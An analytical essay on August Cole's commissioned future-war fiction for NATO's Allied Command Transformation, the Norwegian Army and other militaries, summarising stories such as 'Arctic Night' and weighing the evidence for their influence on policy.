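# August Cole's commissioned fiction for NATO and military institutions

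## Who August Cole is and how a commissioned story is made

August Cole is an American author who writes commissioned short stories about future wars, mostly for armed forces. Since 2021 he has worked through Useful Fiction LLC, a firm he founded with the security analyst Peter W. Singer. Its clients include US Special Operations Command and Allied Command Transformation (ACT), the NATO command in Norfolk, Virginia, that prepares the alliance's forces for the future. A typical story follows a fictional soldier or official through a crisis set some years in the future, with drones, AI software and cyberattacks based on real research. The client gives the story to officers, planners or politicians who might never finish a report on the same subject. The firm also runs workshops in which officers write their own stories.

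Cole covered the defence industry as a journalist for the Wall Street Journal. He then directed the Art of Future Warfare Project at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, from 2014 to 2017, according to his biography there. For the council's anthology *War Stories from the Future* (2015), which Cole edited, the project commissioned established science fiction writers, held contests for newcomers and included his own story about swarm warfare. In the same year he and Singer published *Ghost Fleet*, a novel about a US war against China and Russia. They followed it in 2020 with *Burn-In*, about an FBI agent in an America full of robots. Since February 2026 they have also written "Fictional Intelligence", a monthly column of short stories for the news site Defense One (2026). The subjects in Defense One's *Author Archive* include smart sea mines, hypersonic missiles and unbreakable encryption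 for ordinary citizens.

So Cole sells the method he describes. He has also consulted on "creative futures" at SparkCognition, an AI company, according to *August Cole*, a profile from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Defense One's *Author Archive* for Cole lists him under the company's name, above opinion pieces in which he and a co-author argued that the Pentagon's most essential suppliers would be those that master robotics and AI. This connection is relevant to readers of his stories about military AI, though it doesn't make his fiction advertising for AI. In *Ghost Fleet*, the Americans lose early on partly because they trusted advanced equipment too much. Most accounts of how well the commissions went come from Useful Fiction or its clients. Press coverage is not always independent either. The reporter who wrote Army Times' *Army taps Ghost Fleet authors to write novel on multi-domain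 warfare* (2024) disclosed that she had worked as a consultant for Useful Fiction.

### What counts as useful fiction

In their 2020 article *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*, Cole and Singer define their product as "a hybrid of narrative and research analysis, designed both to entertain and educate". They also call it FICINT, for fictional intelligence, by analogy with HUMINT and SIGINT, the abbreviations for intelligence from human sources and from intercepted signals. The analogy slightly overstates what the fiction provides, because an agency that intercepts a signal learns something about an adversary, while a novelist inventing a plot arranges what he already knew.

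A set of rules limits what the writers can invent. The story takes place on Earth, preferably somewhere readers recognise. Its characters behave as real people would, and plans go wrong as they do in war. "Vaporware" is not allowed, so every technology must already exist or be in development. The story looks no more than a generation or two ahead because, Cole and Singer argue, forecasting beyond that starts to become magic. The writers research it as they would a work of nonfiction and show their sources; *Ghost Fleet* has 27 pages of endnotes. The story must also make readers want to finish it. The pair recall a man who hoped to write a *Ghost Fleet* about American health policy, but the project went no further because, when they asked, he had no characters and no story.

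In the interview *Useful Fiction*, Singer told Evan Anderson (2022) that science fiction is like a milkshake, made for pleasure even if it has some fruit in it, while a white paper is like kale. He compared useful fiction to a smoothie because the writers begin with the nonfiction content and wrap a plot around it. In written testimony to Congress, Singer (2023) added that useful fiction aims to give a white paper's research more impact, not to replace the paper.

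Planning scenarios are closer to commissioned stories. They describe a possible situation so that a staff can work out what to do about it. In "threatcasting", the method of Arizona State University's Threatcasting Lab (2020), groups imagine a person in a particular place facing a threat, then work backwards to the actions that would disrupt that future and the "flags", or warning events, that would show it approaching. Cole and Singer's rules don't call for identifying either actions or flags. In a wargame, players make decisions and an opponent answers them, so the outcome can surprise the designer, whereas a story's author chooses the ending. Useful Fiction sells stories both as reading before a wargame and as a record afterwards, such as *Arctic Night*, written for the Norwegian Army.

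### From the client's report to the briefing

Singer told Anderson that commissions began when organisations that had seen the success of *Ghost Fleet* asked for the same thing "on our topic". The firm had signed 39 contracts by October 2022. In the 2025 interview *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later*, Singer and Cole counted more than 60 partners.

A client often arrives with a finished document. The Australian Defence Force brought a 21-page paper on reforming military education, and the US Army wanted a novel, *Task Force Talon*, to convey the lessons of its operations manual. The main choice at this stage is whether the story may disagree with the document. In *An Eye For A Storm*, the Australian story, Singer and Cole (2021) say they hope to "challenge established thought", but also that the narrative "integrates the ADF report's factual elements and conclusions throughout". It is hard to do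 both. The story follows an officer through an embassy evacuation in the 2030s, and the firm describes it as showing what the strategy would achieve if applied successfully. Such a story may explain the reform very well, but it cannot show the reform failing, which is what a planner would most need to see.

The same doubt applies to Cole and Singer's anthology *The Fourth Age* (2023), made for US Special Operations Command. In the foreword, the command's head, General Bryan Fenton, hopes the stories will make readers think deeply about the future. He also wants the stories to convey the "enduring value" of his forces to senior leaders, elected officials and the public, some of whom decide his budget.

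The next step is research, for which Cole and Singer recommend archives, surveys of specialists and interviews. These also supply the small details of speech and habit that make a scene convincing. The writers choose what to look up and what to cite. The danger is that every weapon in a plot may have a solid reference while the chain of events that links them remains wildly improbable. Endnotes also persuade readers. According to the U.S. Army's *Author discusses theoretical future conflict*, Cole told students that he and Singer had footnoted their novel to build credibility.

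The story then needs a viewpoint character, and Singer advises choosing someone the target reader either is or cares about. For a company whose leaders took no interest in moving their data to the cloud, the firm wrote about a chief executive in row 27 of a commercial flight, on the way to explain to Congress how such a move had failed. The writers also choose an emotion, and can frighten the reader with a bad outcome or make a good one desirable. Singer says every used-car salesman knows that "it's emotion that drives the sale". He imagines a frightened reader concluding, among other things, "that's why we need to buy this system". Fear works just as well for an unlikely danger as for a likely one, and the method doesn't require the writer to state the odds. Cole and Singer ask for a capable adversary and for characters of varied background, partly to guard against bias.

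The ban on vaporware limits which technologies an author can include, but the author still has to decide how well they work in the story. A machine "in development" may arrive late, cost too much or never work outside a laboratory, so a story in which everything connects would follow the rule and still mislead readers. *Burn-In* avoids this problem. Its FBI agent wears glasses that draw on face-recognition cameras across the city, but her data network connects badly with the Washington police's older equipment because the two agencies buy from different budgets.

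There is very little on record about how clients review the stories. Useful Fiction's *What We Do*, the page with the firm's case studies, has nothing on who comments on a draft, what a client may cut or whether one has ever rejected a story. *The Fourth Age* is marked "cleared for public release", so someone in government read it, but the purpose of that review is unclear. The Joint Special Operations University's press says it did not modify the text that Cole and Singer supplied for *Operation LOCK-IN* (2026), which was written in support of the same command. That does not show what the command asked for beforehand. A client could remove an embarrassing failure during review, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

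Some stories are public and others, Singer told Anderson, "have been just for the client", so anyone judging the method sees only the work that clients agreed to show. Published stories can also appear apart from their sponsor, and later readers may then mistake a client's message for independent comment. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reprinted the Australian story for a general readership, and the first Defense One column has the same title, "Mission ahead, heavens above", as a story in *The Fourth Age*.

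The last step is a briefing, in which the authors or the client's staff present the story's lessons to people with the power to act. Cole and Singer wrote in 2020 that more than 75 military and government organisations had invited them to brief on *Ghost Fleet*. For commissioned work, the firm usually names the most senior person reached but does not record what the listeners asked or did afterwards. A briefing also does not guarantee that people understand the message as intended. In the 2025 interview, Cole and Singer complained that a Chinese officer had read *Ghost Fleet* as a case for an American military build-up and that an American professor had taken them for techno-optimists, the reverse of what they meant.

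### The Solarium story

One very short commissioned piece shows most of these steps. In 2019 defence legislation, Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body of legislators, officials and outside experts, to propose a strategy against serious cyberattacks. Its staff conducted more than 300 interviews, held a competition between rival strategies and had outside "red teams" look for weaknesses. Its report, Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020), is 182 pages long. Useful Fiction puts the number of recommendations at 80, the chairmen's letter at the front gives "more than 75", and later tallies start from 82.

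According to Cole and Singer, the commission's most immediate worry was that its work would go unread, like the reports on terrorism before September 2001. So it opened the report with a two-page story by the two writers, "A Warning from Tomorrow".

The narrator is a Senate aide, and so part of the report's intended audience. The aide looks out at a ruined Washington from a borrowed office across the Potomac. Hackers have made treatment plants flush the wrong chemicals into the river, flooded low-lying districts by attacking reservoir sensors, and crashed delivery drones and air taxis into crowds. Refugees from a toxic rail accident in Baltimore are camping in the parks and open spaces beyond the Mall. The aide is drafting an emergency resolution with seven "whereas" clauses, one of which blames AI and automation for connecting networks to physical machinery. The draft breaks off at "the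 government of the United States must…", and the aide concludes that it is too late for any law to help.

The design is neat, because the reader turns the page and finds the list of things the government must do. But none of the recommendations appears in the story, so it cannot show that any of them would have prevented the disaster. The strategy was tested through the interviews, the competition and the red teams. The story also doesn't follow the pair's rule about showing sources. Its only endnote credits a House report on the Homeland Security Act of 2002 for the wording of the resolution, and it gives no source for the water plants, the reservoirs or the air taxis.

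The commission's co-chairman, Representative Mike Gallagher, praised the story for "making the stakes clear to every reader", but a reviewer at the Internet Governance Project, under the heading "Snazzy Start", described Singer and Cole as "pretending to be science fiction writers". *Cyber Solarium and the Sunset of Cybersecurity*, a commentary on the whole report from the Washington think tank CSIS, advised giving low or no priority to recommendations that address "imaginary catastrophes". Opening the report with a vivid story doesn't answer that objection and may well invite it.

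FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute where one of the commissioners chaired a centre, rated about 35 percent of the original 82 recommendations, or roughly 29, as fully implemented. A further 34 percent were close to implementation and 17 percent were on track. The fully implemented share had been 48 percent the year before. Nobody can say how the commission's report would have fared with an ordinary preface, so it would be wrong to credit the story with the successes or blame it for the decline. The commission's report also came with draft bills, which its two chairmen, both members of Congress, could promote.

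### Reach, satisfaction, reported use and effect

Claims about the value of a commissioned story come in four kinds, and they are easy to run together.

Singer told Anderson that 15,000 people had read a story on "education enterprise reform", evidently the Australian one. The firm says the story has had more than a hundred times as many readers as the original paper, which would mean fewer than 150 people had read the paper if both figures describe the same time. That is a real gain, but the figures don't show what readers took away from the story. The firm gives no readership figure for the Solarium story.

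Satisfaction means somebody liked the work. Gallagher's remark is evidence of satisfaction, and so are most of the testimonials in Useful Fiction's *Proven Impact*, such as "You guys crushed it" from a director at Army Futures Command. Useful Fiction, the seller, chose the quotations, so the fact that they all agree is weak evidence.

Reported use is a statement that people did something with the story, such as putting it on a reading list, printing it at the front of a report or discussing it in a meeting. For example, the head of the Marine Corps' special operations command told the firm that its work had "helped drive discussion" of what his command should become by 2040. Such a statement carries more weight when the client makes it and names the occasion.

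A story has an effect if it changes a decision. Showing this requires knowing which decision changed, who made it, and why it would otherwise have gone differently. The firm cites the US Navy's $3.6 billion "Ghost Fleet" programme of uncrewed ships as a sign of the novel's influence, but this shows at most that somebody borrowed the name. In the 2025 interview, Singer and Cole went further and said that useful fiction had made the case for "literally billion-dollar investments that wouldn't have been approved otherwise", but they did not name any of these investments.

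## The stories for NATO's Allied Command Transformation

Cole was working for ACT five years before he and Singer founded their firm. In *Visions of Warfare* (2016), Phillips and Cole collected twelve very short stories about NATO operations in 2036, each followed by discussion questions. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Lofgren, the American officer then in charge of capability development at ACT, called the book a "proof of concept" for futurist prototyping, the command's term for using stories as trial versions of a possible future that planners can discuss.

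### Visions of Warfare: 2036

SciFutures, a company that uses science fiction to help organisations plan, brought the authors together and gave them a profile of the future. It was drawn from ACT's own work, including its Strategic Foresight Analysis, its Framework for Future Alliance Operations and a survey of technology trends. Lofgren wrote that the authors then worked without "military strictures" or any unspoken requirement to be "realistic". Cole and Singer later published stricter rules, which banned vaporware.

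The book's twelve stories have no bylines, so readers can't tell which ones Cole wrote. The credits list ten authors alphabetically, including Cole and the editor, Trina Marie Phillips. Because Cole was also guest editor, he may have contributed to all twelve stories, but it would still be a mistake to quote any one of them as his view of military AI.

"Skyfall" is about autonomous systems, machines that carry out a task without a person directing each step. A NATO force protects a reservoir in Kyrgyzstan with Patroller drones, which tell friend from foe, fly their own routes and return to recharge. Two operators watch over them in case of a fight. Bernardo, the Spanish engineer who designed the drones, has made their satellite links impossible to hack, so the Uzbek insurgents instead send thousands of poorly protected civilian satellites crashing into one another, and the debris destroys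 the military ones. The drones lose GPS and their orders, and fall back on circling the reservoir while the attackers close in.

The software works as Bernardo designed it, but he never planned for losing the whole network at once. The only control left is a laser beacon that he insists on carrying himself, and its battery is dead because he was too confident ever to charge it. When the colonel at the command post demands that the drones engage, Bernardo lies that the control has jammed and throws the beacon into the water. He was the only person who could have intervened, and his commander had no way to bypass him.

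The questions after the story deal mostly with satellites, cyber threats and the limits of autonomy. One is about "when and where" NATO will begin to deploy lethal autonomous systems regularly, which assumes that it will. None is about why a single engineer held the only backup or who should have checked the battery. The battery question is an unfortunate omission, because officers could act on a problem like that right away.

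In "The Taskmasters", a girl of about twelve sits in a shopping centre in Montevideo, using a drone's sensors to search a Polish forest for peacekeepers. Their parkas hide their body heat, so she looks for isolated clouds of exhaled carbon dioxide. When she marks a soldier, the people running the scheme award her points and a drone fires a missile. Children all over the world are doing the same. NATO has traced her signal to the shopping centre, where its AI scans the heart rate, temperature, sweat and brainwaves of everyone in view but finds no threat.

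Nico, an analyst watching the feed from a Mediterranean café, switches off the AI's overlay and notices that one girl is too calm. He switches it back on and finds that her readings are normal, but marks her as a high-value target anyway. When her brain activity jumps, he has the AI block her connection, and a tiny drone hits her with a tranquilliser dart. Spanish commandos dressed as paramedics carry her out to put her on a plane leaving the country.

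The AI looks for signs of agitation and misses someone for whom killing is a game. According to the narrator, no amount of machine learning could top "innate biological understanding and empathy". But the reader knows that Nico is right only because the story repeatedly shows the girl's screen, which Nico can't see. A child absorbed in homework might have looked much the same to him, and nobody in the story can overrule him. If this were taken as a model, an analyst could override the AI on a hunch and have a child seized in a country outside the alliance. One of the questions is how NATO will know when AI alone can't accomplish a mission, but there is no matching question about the analyst.

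"Discern" has a better account of how control gets lost. A brother and sister have written software for the US Army that lets a rifle identify valid targets and steer its bullets around everyone else. French ultra-nationalists steal a batch of the rifles on the way to a NATO demonstration. They plan to use a function that selects targets by ethnicity, which the brother had left in the code because "buyers like options." The software is tamper-proof, so the siblings can't switch it off. They can only change how people appear in the gunmen's goggles, a feature they had added to make the demonstration more dramatic. They cover every face in the crowd with faces from the gunmen's contact lists, and the gunmen start fighting each other.

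The rifle works correctly, in that it would have shot exactly the people it was set to shoot. The rescue depends on luck. As in "Skyfall", a security measure works perfectly but locks out its owners when they need to get in. This is a real design problem for any armed force buying autonomous weapons, and the story makes it easy to remember.

Two other stories repeat Nico's lesson. In "Discord", a man in a Budapest basement listens to the city's network traffic as music and catches a bomb plot. He has the job because computers missed an earlier attack, in which hackers redirected the city's cars to cover a raid on a research hospital. In "None Shall Pass", a French lieutenant leads a squad of semi-autonomous fighting machines against Russian robot tanks, and the narrator remarks that "AI by itself was no match for a human-machine connection". The lieutenant is supposed to supervise the machines,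 but her own machine calms her by slowing her heart through an implant, and later dulls her pain. After she has drawn the fire of every enemy tank in sight, she reflects that being too calm has its drawbacks.

Officers will probably enjoy reading that people like them still matter in 2036. That may be true, but the book never fairly presents the opposite case. The people who take over from a machine and suffer for it are the terrorists in "Rapid Deployment", who switch stolen NATO jeeps to manual and crash them.

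Lofgren offered the book "to provoke a rich debate on the future" and urged readers to join the discussions to come. He hoped that people working on new technology and concepts would assess its ideas. He also quoted Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who said that work that nobody sees as science fiction is "probably not transformative enough".

Parts of the book meet that standard easily. In one story, genetically altered Chinese soldiers give off a scent that terrifies whole cities. In another, two unfit men become supermen within a week. Even "Skyfall" has military satellites with force shields, and its debris knocks out GPS, whose satellites orbit at about 20,000 kilometres, far above most civilian craft. But a story's strangeness doesn't show how likely it is, and the discussion questions seldom address likelihood. One is whether extremists might use genetic engineering to build a superior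 force, but none is about which of the twelve futures is the least likely, and why. A planner would want to know that before spending money on any of them.

### A sixth domain of operations

In "Truth Bombs", also in the 2036 book, an American captain flies high above Estonia in a converted AWACS, a Cold War radar aircraft. She directs volunteers across the alliance who attach fact-checks to Russian propaganda on a social network in Tallinn. The story ends before anyone in Tallinn changes their mind. Four years after the book came out, ACT's Innovation Hub, which gathers ideas from outside NATO, published *Cognitive, a 6th Domain of Operations?*, a longer work on the same kind of conflict by Cole and Hervé Le Guyader. Le Guyader is a French engineer who headed innovation at ENSC, a school of cognitive engineering in Bordeaux.

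NATO's five domains of operations are land, sea, air, cyber and space. Le Guyader proposed the human mind as the sixth in an essay for an ACT study of warfare in 2040. According to his account in *Cognitive Warfare* (Claverie, Prébot et al., 2022), ACT then asked him to develop the idea in a second essay, again as "FICINT". The 2036 writers had received a profile and a free hand, but this time ACT knew what the story would argue for when it commissioned it.

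The document consists of three linked stories set in 2028. Most of this plot summary comes from *NATO's literary fiction*, an article by a hostile critic, Clare Bailey, in the Socialist Correspondent. The enemy is Libertas, a European movement that wants to speed up the collapse of the old alliances and national borders because it believes they will bring back the wars of the twentieth century. It recruits through schemes such as the Erasmus student exchange. A man called Dekker learns from a computer model, which alerts him through the cuffs of his suit, that Libertas has been steering his daughter Corinne's online life for more than eight years. It has influenced everything from the films she loves to "the friends she thought she chose". That puts the start of its influence around 2020, when the document first reached readers.

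That is a frightening idea, and a good example of what fiction can do for a dry subject. The passage also contains a machine judgement that nobody questions. The model draws a simple conclusion from complex calculations, and Bailey's excerpt doesn't give the level of confidence in that conclusion or a way for Dekker to check it. To find out who has been manipulating Corinne, the software also has to go through her social networks.

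In a conversation in Tallinn, a Professor Béthany makes the case for a new domain to a General Weaver, who has the same title as ACT's real commander. Weaver asks whether the "Human Domain" is just another name for the cognitive one. Béthany says it is much wider and names 26 of the sciences behind it, from political science and linguistics to voting systems and religious studies. He says adversaries are studying these subjects to find the alliance's weak points. Weaver is already convinced of the importance of cognitive warfare, meaning attempts to change how an opponent's people and leaders perceive, reason and decide. He mostly asks questions, and nobody in the excerpt that Le Guyader reprinted argues that five domains are enough.

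Le Guyader set out the reasoning more formally in his 2022 chapter. He admitted that NATO's doctrine has no clear definition of a domain of operations, so he borrowed a test from two authors at Johns Hopkins University, Patrick Allen and Dennis Gilbert. A domain must:

- need unique capabilities;
- not fall entirely inside another domain;
- have room for both friendly and opposing forces;
- be open to control;
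- work in synergy with other domains;
- allow asymmetric actions across domains.

Le Guyader wrote that the human domain "clearly" has all six features, but he did not go through them. He argued that a merely cognitive domain would lack the second feature because cognition is only a part of being human. But a few paragraphs later he described the sciences behind the human domain as encompassing "all of the five existing domains". If they do, then land, sea, air, cyber and space all lack the second feature too. It is also hard to see how an armed force would exert control over a domain made of philosophy, law and education.

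Le Guyader noted that making something a domain of operations means working out its doctrine, organisation, training, equipment and personnel. He wanted the system that will replace NATO's AWACS aircraft in 2035 to cover all six domains.

Other writers on the subject accepted the threat but doubted the proposed solution, a separate cognitive domain. In *La guerre cognitive* (2021), David Pappalardo, a French air force officer, pointed out that commanders have always tried to act on the enemy's mind, though he thought digital technology had made this more urgent. He was unsure that a new domain was needed. He argued that dividing war into ever smaller categories doesn't guarantee better handling of the problem, especially when the aim is to combine effects from every domain. *There Is No Need For A Cognitive Domain* also rejects the proposal and suggests looking at alternatives, such as a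 distinction between domains and "dimensions". The case against a separate domain seems stronger, because persuasion and deception are part of operations on land, at sea and online, and commanders there could easily leave them to whoever ran the new domain.

According to Pappalardo, ACT's commander began work on achieving cognitive superiority after the stories came out. Le Guyader wrote that the essay had carried the idea of a sixth domain to "NATO's highest echelons". This is the closest any of Cole's work for ACT has come to showing an effect, but Le Guyader was judging his own essay, and the sequence of events doesn't show that the fiction was the cause. The NATO Innovation Hub (2020) was making a similar case that November, in a 45-page study arguing that cognitive warfare differs enough from information warfare to need separate treatment. General André Lanata, who commanded ACT when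 the stories came out, later wrote a preface to the volume containing Le Guyader's chapter. He praised the research on cognitive warfare and did not mention a sixth domain.

NATO's interest in cognitive warfare has lasted better than the proposal to make it an operational domain. In a foreword for The Three Swords (2025), the magazine of NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, ACT's commander warned that "we could lose battles before they have even begun" and called for innovation in training forces, educating citizens and defending the information environment. NATO now also has a Cognitive Warfare Concept, which guides how its staffs think about the problem but doesn't make it a domain like land or sea. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that the alliance's doctrine should go further and replace "reactive narrative defense" with "persistent narrative offense".

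### Do the stories rehearse policy?

Bailey thinks the Innovation Hub was using fiction to test language for a change NATO's leaders had already chosen. In her view, the alliance wanted to stop calling itself defensive, become a global "security" organisation and be openly offensive. She thinks the result appeared in an April 2022 speech in which Liz Truss, then British foreign secretary, called for a "global NATO".

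She is largely right about the rehearsal. One character in the stories says that NATO's main issue is its position "between being a defense actor or being a security actor". Le Guyader's first essay had already recommended treating global security as the stake, and he says ACT ordered the second to develop the sixth-domain idea. The authors hid little of this. Bailey reports that they wrote in the form of a story "so the reader may better understand". ACT's commander wrote in the foreword that science fiction could foster the thinking the alliance needed to adapt.

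Bailey has much less evidence that the stories prepared NATO to go on the offensive. In the passages she quotes, Libertas attacks and its targets find out years too late. In the Tallinn conversation, too, the adversaries are building the weapons. She shows no link between a Hub document and a British minister's speech two years later. The Small Wars Journal article also weakens her case, because it urges NATO to take the offensive, which would have little point if NATO had already decided to. Her starting point is clear from her statement that NATO "at last succeeded in provoking Russia to act in Ukraine".

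Her objection does apply to the way ACT used the method. A command deciding whether it needs a new domain should hear the best case against one, but ACT asked one of the idea's chief advocates to write the story, with help from a professional novelist. A companion story in which the new domain produces a large staff and a quarrel over who is responsible, but doesn't protect Corinne, would have given General Weaver a choice to make.

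### Known Enemies and later work

Cole also wrote "Known Enemies" for the Innovation Hub. NOSI, a website that collects links on naval and military affairs, lists it as part of his contribution to the Hub's study of NATO operations in 2040, but does not describe the plot. The Parliament's *Stranger than fiction*, an article about NATO's interest in science fiction, describes a story Cole wrote for the Hub but does not name it; it is possibly "Known Enemies". In that story, robot dogs malfunction in extreme heat and have trouble telling friend from foe. The dogs are a useful correction to the Patrollers of "Skyfall", which never mistake one side for the other. Heat is an ordinary, believable cause of failure, and a buyer could test for it before signing a contract. The article notes that four-legged robots have guarded an American air base in Florida.

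The NATO Defense College in Rome produced NATO 2099, the graphic novel and anthology described in its *About NATO 2099*, as a separate project for the alliance's 75th anniversary.

Cole's firm, Useful Fiction, has more recently made a project for NATO called "Quantum", apparently about quantum technology. A page of the firm's work shows the project on display in the lobby of NATO's headquarters, but includes no text or date and doesn't say who commissioned it. Nobody has reported how many people read it there.

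Useful Fiction publishes one comment from ACT's headquarters, in which the chief of staff for strategic plans and policy calls the team "knowledgeable, courteous, and friendly" and thanks them for "timely and quality products". The officer was evidently satisfied, but the praise is generic and doesn't mention a specific story, reader or decision.

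## Stories for national armed forces and a defence laboratory

Cole wrote *Arctic Night* for the Norwegian Army in connection with Hæren mot 2040 ("The Army towards 2040"), the Army's project on its own future. In the story, a battle-management AI called AESIR is central to the defence of northern Norway, and a human officer nearly gets in the way. In ACT's stories about 2036, by contrast, people usually have to correct the machines.

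### The war in "Arctic Night"

When the story opens, NATO has broken up. Russia forced a land corridor through Lithuania to Kaliningrad, and only American, Polish, Norwegian and Baltic troops arrived quickly enough to fight. They eventually stopped the Russians, but their losses were so heavy that political support for the alliance collapsed. Norway has since cut its troop numbers and bought robots that can lie dormant for years. Its plan for the far north, the Finnmark Denial Zone, is to contain any invasion there with these robots and campaigns to influence opinion.

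Russian commandos then seize SinoPort, a Chinese-run port in Kirkenes, and hold its staff hostage. Hundreds of thousands of Chinese tourists are spending the summer in Norway, so Beijing has its own reasons to get involved.

Corporal Lund and Specialist Raabe watch a fjord from a vehicle dug into a hillside. AESIR, an AI that can run the whole area of operations alone or work under larger AIs at the defence ministry, shows them two Russian landing craft carrying marines and robot artillery. With a wave of her hand, Raabe sends a dozen drones to disable the craft without destroying them. Standing Order 2028 lets her and Lund attack any foreign unmanned system that poses a threat, but allows "no targeting humans until there is a demonstrated threat to Norwegian lives".

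Then the vehicle loses power and everything inside goes dark. The two soldiers scramble out, cut off from AESIR and so from the satellites, the sensors scattered around the fjord and the jets to the south. Lund runs up the hill to see for himself, but AESIR comes back before he has to decide anything. This is a wasted opportunity, because any army that depends on a network has to expect to lose it, and two soldiers who couldn't follow the battle and had a strict order about whom they may shoot would have had hard decisions to make.

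AESIR attributes the attack on the vehicle to a Chinese energy weapon. Raabe wonders why China would want the Russians to land. She gets no answer, and neither soldier checks how certain the AI is, though a mistake could set Norway against a second great power.

The marines get ashore, and a Norwegian robot submarine destroys the landing craft only when they are heading back to Russian waters. "Should have hit them on the way in," Raabe says. Lund checks with AESIR and tells her the order didn't allow it.

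The rule has drawbacks, though it sounds humane and simple. Russia can protect any weapon by putting a marine on board. Norway lets armed reinforcements land, then destroys their transport as it leaves, when it is hardly a threat. Raabe also brings up the Chinese, whose lives the order doesn't cover, but AESIR is already telling Lund to move. The best reason to give officers the story is that they could usefully argue about that order for an hour.

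A cargo drone takes the pair to Kirkenes, where they follow AESIR's arrows through the town without knowing exactly where they are going. The drone, which belongs to a delivery company, switches between camouflage and the company's bright colours. An enemy who noticed this would have good reason to shoot down every delivery drone in Norway. AESIR then orders the soldiers to guard a drone-charging station on the roof of a block of flats for the elderly. Lund thinks that the machines can take care of themselves and that he is too exposed up there, but he stays. The story mentions no limit on when an AI may order Norwegian soldiers into danger, although Standing Order 2028 limits when Norway's machines may attack people.

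### Going around the major

Ingrid Torlund, a former special forces sergeant who lost both arms in the Baltic fighting, now looks after Chinese tourists at a resort near Tromsø. An Army major has turned the resort into a depot for battle robots. She thinks he has put his rocket batteries in the wrong place and asks to consult AESIR. He refuses, but AESIR has noted that she is still a reservist and recommends using her. The major passes this on without enthusiasm, then stiffens when she refers to "our positions".

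Moments later, Chinese robots start dropping towards the coast, and the major concludes that they are targeting the resort. Torlund snatches the major's augmented-reality glasses, runs into the courtyard for a clearer connection and logs in with an eye scan. She acts without his permission because he controls her only way of reaching AESIR, and because his weapons may be about to start a fight that Norway can't win. If this were a strike, she reasons, they would already be dead. Chinese state media have been claiming that the tourists want to be rescued, so the robots have probably come to do that on camera.

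She sends the rocket batteries into underground loading bays, gives AESIR her assessment of the situation and waits. The Norwegian weapons do not fire. The robots put on a show of force around the tourists' camp, the pictures reach billions of people, and the Russian marines turn back.

Torlund is right, but she takes an enormous risk. If she had been wrong, she would have put away the depot's rockets just as an attack arrived, using equipment she had taken from the officer in command. AESIR lets her do this because her clearances are current. It makes sense for an experienced reservist to be able to tell the AI something the major has missed, but it is much less clear that she should also be able to move his weapons. The story combines these two permissions, and an army that wanted such a system would have to separate them.

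It is also unclear whether Torlund made any difference, because Cole never shows what AESIR would have done without her. She knows that she is "just one of thousands of inputs", though she likes to think her input counts for more. "The Taskmasters", by contrast, shows the analyst overruling his AI.

A different Norwegian decision seems to have done more to settle the crisis. The Army's electronic warfare teams keep the network around the port open to everybody on principle. This lets a captive Chinese engineer, Wei Ling, send pictures from the implants in his eyes to China's security ministry. Chinese combat robots then burst out of shipping containers at the port and kill the Russian commandos.

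China is the winner in "Arctic Night", which NOSI describes as a story about war against an increasingly aggressive Russia. China fights a battle in one Norwegian town and lands an armed force near another, and Norway can only adjust its containment zone around that force. The narrator admits that the robots failed to deter Russia, so Cole did let his client's future army fail at something important, even if nearly all of its equipment works perfectly.

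### What the Norwegian Army did with the story

According to Useful Fiction, "Arctic Night" distilled the main lessons of a series of wargames and exercises the Army had run on future conflict, AI and autonomous systems. The firm, which sold the story, says it was used in briefings "all the way up to the Minister of Defense," but doesn't date the briefings, name the minister or identify any decision that followed.

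The firm also doesn't identify which parts of the plot came from the wargames, so readers can't tell whether China's intervention is something officers learned by playing against each other or an interesting idea of Cole's that was never tested.

The Norwegian military journal Stratagem, which republished Cole's story, confirms that he wrote it in connection with the Army's project, but its introduction doesn't mention the wargames or the minister. The journal invited three Army officers with an interest in technology to comment. Langhelle's piece is headlined "Realistic or utopia?" and Geiner's "Can science fiction have military value?" The headlines don't reveal what either man concluded, but these are the right questions, and the journal did well to put them to officers who had no story of their own to promote.

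The Army's own plans also look ahead to 2040. Forsvaret, the Norwegian Armed Forces, has revised the Army's 2021 development concept because Norway's strategic situation and the character of war have changed. The new version calls for an army that can inflict much heavier losses and hold out longer, whereas Torlund wins without a shot in Cole's story. Its introduction attributes the proposed solution to scenario analyses and doesn't mention the story. The story may still have influenced some of the people involved, but the concept gives no reason to assume so.

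### The same author without a plot

Cole has also advised Norway in nonfiction. *Autonomy and Asymmetry*, a paper on the Norwegian government's website, considers the country's defence from 2022 to 2042. Cole wrote it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and it describes Finland and Sweden as on their way into NATO. He recommends investing in weapons "capable of semi- or fully autonomous target selection", small units with rocket artillery, and thousands of portable anti-tank missiles instead of hundreds. He sums up the missile proposal as "Javelin in every closet".

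The paper makes the same basic argument as the one behind the Finnmark Denial Zone. It argues that Norway has a small force to cover more than 385,000 square kilometres of territory and 25,000 kilometres of coast, so machines should do much of the patrolling and some of the fighting. The paper is easier to argue with than the story because it gives spending figures. Cole writes that drones account for less than 1 percent of forecast spending on air forces from 2021 to 2028, and under 5 percent on land forces. An official can check those figures and ask what the Army would have to give up to raise them. The paper also concedes that robots have "logistical challenges and operational limits" and warns against relying too much on vulnerable systems, whereas in the story hundreds of robots come out of their caves apparently in working order.

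"Arctic Night" deals better than the paper with the question of whom the machines may kill. In the paper, Cole calls the responsible use of armed autonomous drones in northern Norway a new issue that needs defining, but he doesn't propose a rule. The story includes one and shows two soldiers who have to live with it. This is an advantage of fiction, even when the plot is unlikely.

Both works express the same man's opinion, so officers who read both are not getting two independent views. The paper has 37 endnotes, and the one on cognitive warfare cites ACT's Innovation Hub, which had published Cole's fiction on the subject.

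### Britain, Australia and the United States

The British Army's question was much broader. According to Task & Purpose's *The Future of Warfighting*, it asked Cole what the operating environment would look like in the 2030s. He answered with "Automated Valor", in which soldiers of a British Commonwealth Legion fight Chinese forces from a 3-D-printed vehicle. The headline also mentions pulse mortars, exploding "roaches" and "open-market air support". Almost any well-researched battle story would answer that question, so it is hard to see how the Army could have judged how good his answer was. The story ran in Proceedings, the monthly magazine of the US Naval Institute, which gave it an audience well beyond the British Army.

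The Australian commission, *An Eye For A Storm*, was about people more than weapons. Singer and Cole open its introduction with a quotation about the commander as the central figure in the stories people tell about war. Besides giving a readership figure, Useful Fiction says that Australia's chief of defence and at least seven American four-star officers read the story. Even such senior readership is evidence only of the story's reach.

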